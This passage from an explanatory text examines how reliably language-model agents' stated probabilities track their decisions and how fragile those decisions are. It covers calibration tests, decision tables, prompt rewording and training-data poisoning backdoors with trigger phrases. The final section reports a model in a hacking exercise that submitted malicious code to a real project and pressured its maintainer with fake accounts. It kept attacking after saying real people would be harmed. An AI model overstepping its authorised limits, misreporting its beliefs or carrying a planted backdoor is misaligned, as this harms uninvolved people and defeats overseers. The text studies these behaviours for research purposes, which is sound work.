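Yamin and colleagues compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions, without assuming anything about the models' utilities. The four medical settings were structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For 200 cases in each setting, they asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

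One test is whether the stated probability contains all the model's information relevant to the decision. If it does, then among patients with the same stated probability, the model's decision should not help predict who is ill. All 16 combinations of model and setting failed this test. To measure the size of the failure, Yamin and colleagues trained a separate program to predict the illness from the stated probability, then added the model's decision as an input and recorded how much the squared error fell.

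The other test is whether decisions follow the stated probability. As that probability rises, the model should shift towards acts that are relatively better if the patient is ill. This clearly happened at every step in nine combinations. Six more were consistent with a weaker requirement, which also permits decisions to stay the same. Llama's decisions about fever violated even the weaker requirement.

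| Model | Average fall in error from adding the decision (95% interval) | Fall in error for heart disease | Settings with a clear rise at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 9.9% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 18.4% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 22.4% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 14.6% | 2 of 4 |

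Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated beliefs are imperfect summaries of what models know, but that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. There is a good case for this reading, since few people could state a probability that captured everything behind their decisions, and the models' decisions added little to their stated probabilities, an average improvement of about 5 per cent. The stronger models' answers were also fairly stable. When the prompt said that squared error would determine the score, the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as when the same prompt was repeated, while Llama's changed much more.

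The averages look less reassuring when broken down by setting. For heart disease, the decision reduced the error by 10 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. To be consistent, a stated probability should also equal the average of the probabilities the model would state after learning one more fact about the patient, weighted by how likely each answer is. The models typically deviated from this average more than a simple statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

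When the dangerous state is rare, a small fall in squared error can also correspond to a large difference in risk between cases. Suppose an agent states a 2 per cent probability of no backup for a large group of migrations, runs the script in three-quarters of them and tests first in the rest. The backup is missing in 0.2 per cent of the cases where it ran the script and 7.4 per cent of the cases where it tested. Knowing the agent's decision would reduce the squared error by only about 5 per cent, even though the two rates differ by a factor of 37. The agent chose well in both groups despite stating the wrong probability for each. With a 0.2 per cent chance of no backup, R's radius is 2.2 per cent, five times the radius calculated from the stated probability.

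The encouraging reading is reasonable for finding out roughly which patients a model rates as high-risk. It is much weaker support for using a stated probability in the radius formula, where the difference between 2 and 2.4 per cent decides which act is best.

Passing both tests wouldn't solve this. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes is indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from some nearly rational agent that holds the stated belief. They add that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. Honest reports could also be on the wrong scale. With two states, both tests depend only on how the stated probabilities rank the cases, including ties. A model could therefore pass even if the odds behind its decisions were always ten times the odds it stated, so that it acted on 17 per cent whenever it stated 2 per cent. These are the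 two no-backup probabilities in the rescaling example, where R's radius was 0.43 per cent with one and 3.5 per cent with the other.

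## Estimating fragility for a learned model

Researchers can still estimate how fragile a language model's decisions are, but none of their methods measures the model's own robustness radius. In the most direct method, the model does not choose the action itself.

### A decision table around the model

In some agents, the model estimates how likely each state is, and ordinary code picks the act. *DeLLMa* (2024) is an early example, in which the language model forecasts the states and supplies the utilities. A program then draws states from the forecast, averages each act's utility over the draws and returns the act with the highest average. Once the probabilities and utilities are in a table, the same program can compute Δ/(Δ+M) for each rival act, which gives a true robustness radius for the table.

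If the list of states is short, the program should use the probabilities directly instead of sampling, because 100 random draws from the migration prior have a 13 per cent chance of missing the no-backup state.

In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) tested a language model on a simulated coding task with known probabilities. They compared letting the model choose its own actions with having it estimate the probabilities and passing those estimates to a standard optimisation program. The program's decisions were as good as they would have been with the true probabilities. The model did worse when it chose for itself, so its weakness was in turning its estimates into decisions.

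Their main system handles simulated customer support for phone problems. A controller converts each conversation into a state, looks up the precomputed best move, and makes that move without calling the model. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 29 per cent of the tasks alone and 96 per cent with the controller. Writing the computed moves into a model's prompt also improved its accuracy, but the model still chose every move. A radius from the table therefore applies only if the code carries out the act, because an agent that reads "run the script, radius 0.43 per cent" may still choose a different act.

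The radius also doesn't cover decisions that the table leaves to the model. Vatsa and Eiers suggest replaying a draft controller over an agent's logs to see how many of its turns the table would settle. In phone support, the table would settle nearly all of Claude Opus 5.5's turns. It would settle only a small share of an agent's turns when fixing problems in SymPy, a mathematics library, because most of that work is writing code. For example, a table can be used to choose between running a migration script and testing it, but not to write the script.

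The model may also give different probabilities each time it is asked. Suppose it gives no backup a probability of 1 per cent, then 2 per cent, then 3 per cent, and the other two states keep their relative probabilities. At 1 per cent, running the script (R) is the best act and has a radius of 1.4 per cent. At 2 per cent, R is still best, but its radius is 0.43 per cent. At 3 per cent, testing on a copy (T) is best, with a radius of 14 per cent. Raising a state's probability from p to p′ takes a contamination of (p′−p)/(1−p), so the step from 2 to 3 per cent takes about 1 per cent, more than twice R's radius at 2 per cent. An analyst can ask the question many times in different words and compare the spread of the answers with the radius. Averaging the answers removes some of the noise but doesn't correct an error they all share.

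### Inferring a belief and a threshold

If the model has to make the choice itself, researchers can try to infer its belief from its answers to many related questions. Smolin and Wilder did this for nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains. In medical screening, the unknown was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the party game Werewolf, it was whether a particular player was secretly a werewolf. In forecasting social science experiments, it was which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

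Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each domain and asked for 16 outputs per case. Three were judgements of probability, given as a number, a position on a five-point scale and a choice among five ranges. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were decisions with instructions to act above a probability threshold of 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent. Smolin and Wilder expressed each threshold directly, as a bet, and as how much worse one mistake is than the other. For example, a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking if the probability of illness is above 20 per cent. The same threshold applies if missing an ill patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one.

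They then assumed that a single hidden number z, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 outputs for a case. The stated probability varies at random around z. For each decision, the log-odds of acting are

α + β × (log-odds of z),

where β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. The larger β is, the more sharply the model switches from not acting to acting. It is equally likely to do either when the log-odds of z are −α/β, and that value of z is its inferred threshold. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from some of the outputs and predicted the others.

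For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs. Both figures were much lower for weak models. Adding a second hidden number or a more flexible curve made almost no difference. For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate even for a version of the instructions or a domain not used to make the estimates. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other outputs combined. This result is more favourable to stated beliefs than that of Yamin and colleagues.

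Because the instructions fixed the payoffs, Smolin and Wilder could also compare the inferred thresholds with the correct ones. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close. Qwen3 32B's and Gemma 3 4B's were further off and varied across the three versions, even though all three described the same decision. For instance, weaker models often needed a stronger belief before they would act on a bet. Such differences were largely absent in the strongest model.

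This comparison helps with the rescaling problem, in which a model's choices fit many combinations of beliefs and utilities. If a model is told to act at a probability of 33.3 per cent but acts on odds ten times those it states, it will start acting at a stated probability of 4.8 per cent. Thresholds close to the instructed ones are evidence against such a mismatch, but only for decisions where the prompt supplies the threshold or the payoffs. In the plain decision, Smolin and Wilder took z from the stated probability, and nothing independent fixes its scale.

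### The radius for two states

With a belief and a threshold, one can calculate a radius without knowing the utilities. Suppose it is best to screen a patient if the probability of illness is at least τ, and the model's belief p is higher than that. The worst contamination puts all its probability on the patient being healthy, which lowers the belief to (1−ε)p. Screening stays best as long as (1−ε)p ≥ τ, so its radius is

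1 − τ/p.

For screening, Δ/(Δ+M) equals (p−τ)/p, because its advantage Δ is proportional to p−τ and its worst shortfall M is proportional to τ, with the same constant.

If p is 0.30 and τ is 0.25, the radius is 16.7 per cent. Suppose that rewording the prompt lowers the stated belief to 0.24, a fall of a fifth. This has the effect of 20 per cent contamination, which exceeds the radius, so not screening becomes the best act. When the belief is below the threshold, the worst contamination puts all its probability on illness, and the radius is (τ−p)/(1−p). After the rewording, the radius is only 1.3 per cent.

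In the migration, the formula gives R's usual radius of 0.43 per cent if the correct script and the recoverable fault keep their relative probabilities.

An error in the threshold can matter as much as an error in the belief. Suppose the model's belief is 0.30. If it acts only above 0.29 when the instructions describe a bet, the radius shrinks to 3.3 per cent. If it acts only above 0.31, it doesn't act. Anyone calculating a radius for a weaker model should therefore infer the threshold from the wording the agent will see.

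The belief may also change from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases per domain, five separate times per case. After each piece of reasoning, the model stated a probability five times. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A radius calculated from one run may therefore not apply to the next run of the same prompt.

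Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions with two states and left longer tasks to later work. They also dropped any case in which a model failed to give all 16 outputs in readable form. For Llama 3.1 70B, this removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases.

Another possible source for p is the model's internal activity. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) defines a model's internal belief as the estimate that a linear formula can read from the activity that feeds into its choice of action. The researchers used games because the correct quantity to look for is known there. They stress that finding this information doesn't show that the model uses it, and separately measure the gap between the internal belief and the action. A radius based on an internal belief would also require measuring that gap.

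### Counting changes of action

A simpler method is to run the agent many times with reworded prompts and count how often the action changes. This doesn't require estimating the agent's beliefs or utilities, but the count includes changes caused by random variation as well as by shifts in belief.

Suppose a model follows Smolin and Wilder's formula with a threshold of 0.25, and rewording lowers its belief from 0.30 to 0.24, as before. The table shows how often the rewording would change its action if the model switched sharply at the threshold (β = 10) or gradually (β = 2).

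| | Acts on original prompt | Acts on reworded prompt | Two runs of original differ | Original and reworded runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp switch, β = 10 | 93% | 37% | 14% | 61% |
| Gradual switch, β = 2 | 62% | 47% | 47% | 51% |

The belief changes by the same amount in both rows. Rewording the prompt raises the rate of disagreement from 14 to 61 per cent when the switch between actions is sharp, but only from 47 to 51 per cent when it is gradual. The first figure in each comparison is the rate for identical prompts, and an action-change rate means little without it.

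Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) included that comparison in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*. They wrote 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations, and reworded the ethically important phrases to five different degrees. Three models answered each version ten times. On average, fewer than 9 per cent of the answers to reworded cases differed from the model's usual answer, compared with 3 per cent for identical prompts. The difference was not statistically significant. When they reversed the meaning of the phrases, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment, the rate rose sharply, so the models were responding to the content of the cases.

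A steady answer doesn't show that the decision has a large margin. A model that switches very sharply when its belief crosses 0.25 gives the same steady answer whether that belief is 0.26 or 0.90. When 25 physicians answered the same 50 cases, neither option got more than 70 per cent of the votes in 24 of them. The models usually gave the same answer every time, and they were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. The physicians may have disagreed about values, so a model with firm priorities could still have had a wide margin on those cases, but we can't tell from its consistency whether it did.

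The results also apply only to the version tested. When Chandak and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases, although the newer model was even more consistent with itself.

Wording can matter much more when the agent has no fixed options. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes agents that were free to decide what to do with a set of public service records. With the original prompt, a Llama model produced something in 53 per cent of runs. Two rewordings with the same meaning raised this to between 80 and 100 per cent. In an education scenario, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60 per cent of runs with the original prompt, none with one rewording and all with the other. Each version had only ten runs, but a difference between none and all ten is hard to attribute to chance. The broad type of outcome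 for each model stayed the same throughout, so how much wording matters depends partly on what counts as a different action.

Some changes of action are improvements. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested how eleven models reacted when a user questioned their answers, using about 760,000 replays of conversations with and without the user's objection. Some models reworked the problem and corrected a mistake, while others gave up correct answers without reworking the problem. A single rate of changed answers does not distinguish between these cases. The objections had several times more effect on questions where the model was close to undecided, as expected if the change depends on the margin. Yet for the most affected models, about half of the total effect came from questions on which the model had been certain.

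A capable agent cannot necessarily predict its own fragility, so asking it whether a change to the prompt would alter its action may not be a reliable way to save time. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tests such predictions by comparing them with the model's most common answers before and after the change. Several of the strongest models beat a simple baseline by less than smaller models did.

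Rewordings are also only a sample of the possible changes, whereas the radius depends on the worst one. If an agent chooses the same act in 100 randomly chosen rewordings, its act could still change in as many as 3 per cent of all rewordings. Even a true rate of zero wouldn't rule out an untried prompt that changes the act.

### Changing the training data

Researchers can also contaminate a model's training data and see what changes. The contaminated share of the data is quite different from ε.

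Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest experiments of this kind at the time. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. An attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

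The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so the result depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained existing models further.

Contaminating a prior works differently from poisoning a model's training data. Before any evidence arrives, a contamination of 0.00016 per cent can change an event's probability by at most 0.00016 percentage points, and a share 22 times larger can change it by up to 22 times as much. The poisoned models behaved normally until they saw the trigger, and then their output changed completely.

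The trigger acts as evidence that a document is poisoned. If it appears in every poisoned document and in one clean document in a billion, the formula for updating a contaminated prior implies that poisoned documents make up more than 99.9 per cent of the documents containing the trigger, at either share. An ideal predictor of the training text would therefore write gibberish after the trigger in both cases, which may partly explain why the share mattered so little. But an ideal predictor would also have learned the trigger from 100 documents, so the failure at that number must come from how networks learn.

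The documents also don't have to change a belief about any state of the world. In one experiment, the extra training taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger phrase and to refuse those that didn't. This changed how the model responded to requests, and there is no prior over states in which to look for the change.

When the prior comes from counting records, as it can in a table built from an agent's logs, changing a share of the records can move an equal share of the prior. The 500 past migrations behind the 2 per cent estimate would divide into 450 correct scripts, 40 recoverable faults and 10 cases with no backup. R's radius is 0.43 per cent, so changing two records (0.4 per cent) from "correct" to "no backup" isn't enough to change the best act, but changing three (0.6 per cent) makes T the best act.

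Removing records corresponds to trimming. T would catch up with R only if someone removed 60 of the correct scripts. That is 12 per cent of the records, which is R's trimming radius. If the counts were 450, 35 and 15, T would be best, and removing three of the no-backup records would make R best. Removing five records at random would make R best only about once in 5,000 tries.

A similar gap between chosen and random removals appears in rankings of language models, which websites compile from millions of votes on which of two answers is better. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes one ranking in which removing a chosen 0.00348 per cent of the votes changed the top model. When the researchers removed 1 per cent at random, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. That was the least stable ranking they tested, and in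 nearly all the others the top model never changed in the random trials. A random test can therefore make a result look secure even though a few data points decide it.

These researchers could recompute a ranking after each removal, but doing the same for a language model means retraining it each time. Souly and colleagues needed 72 training runs to compare three amounts of one kind of poisoned data, so nobody could search this way for the few documents that most affect an agent's decision about a migration.

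### An attack that continued when the facts changed

All of these methods look for a change of action, but some harmful actions stay the same when the agent's stated belief changes. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, while referring to the people it was attacking as "personas".

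In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether the model had a wrong belief and would have stopped had it known that the maintainer was real. They took the model's own summary of its work, written just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue. In separate conversations, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

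After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, β would be close to zero for this decision, so the threshold −α/β would be meaningless. An analyst who varied the stated belief and watched the act would conclude that the act had a very large robustness radius.

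The model may have acted on a different belief from the one it stated when asked. During attacks it often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, but gave poor reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers who use Claude write such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. In many other attacks it didn't mention harm at all. In either case, correcting the stated probability would not have protected the maintainer.

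A direct instruction had more effect than the facts. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

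Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. When it didn't, the reasons it wrote down were mostly practical, such as being unable to create an account. If those reasons are a fair guide, the model's choice depended on whether the attack would work, and a table with only the states "real person" and "simulated person" would have left out that uncertainty.
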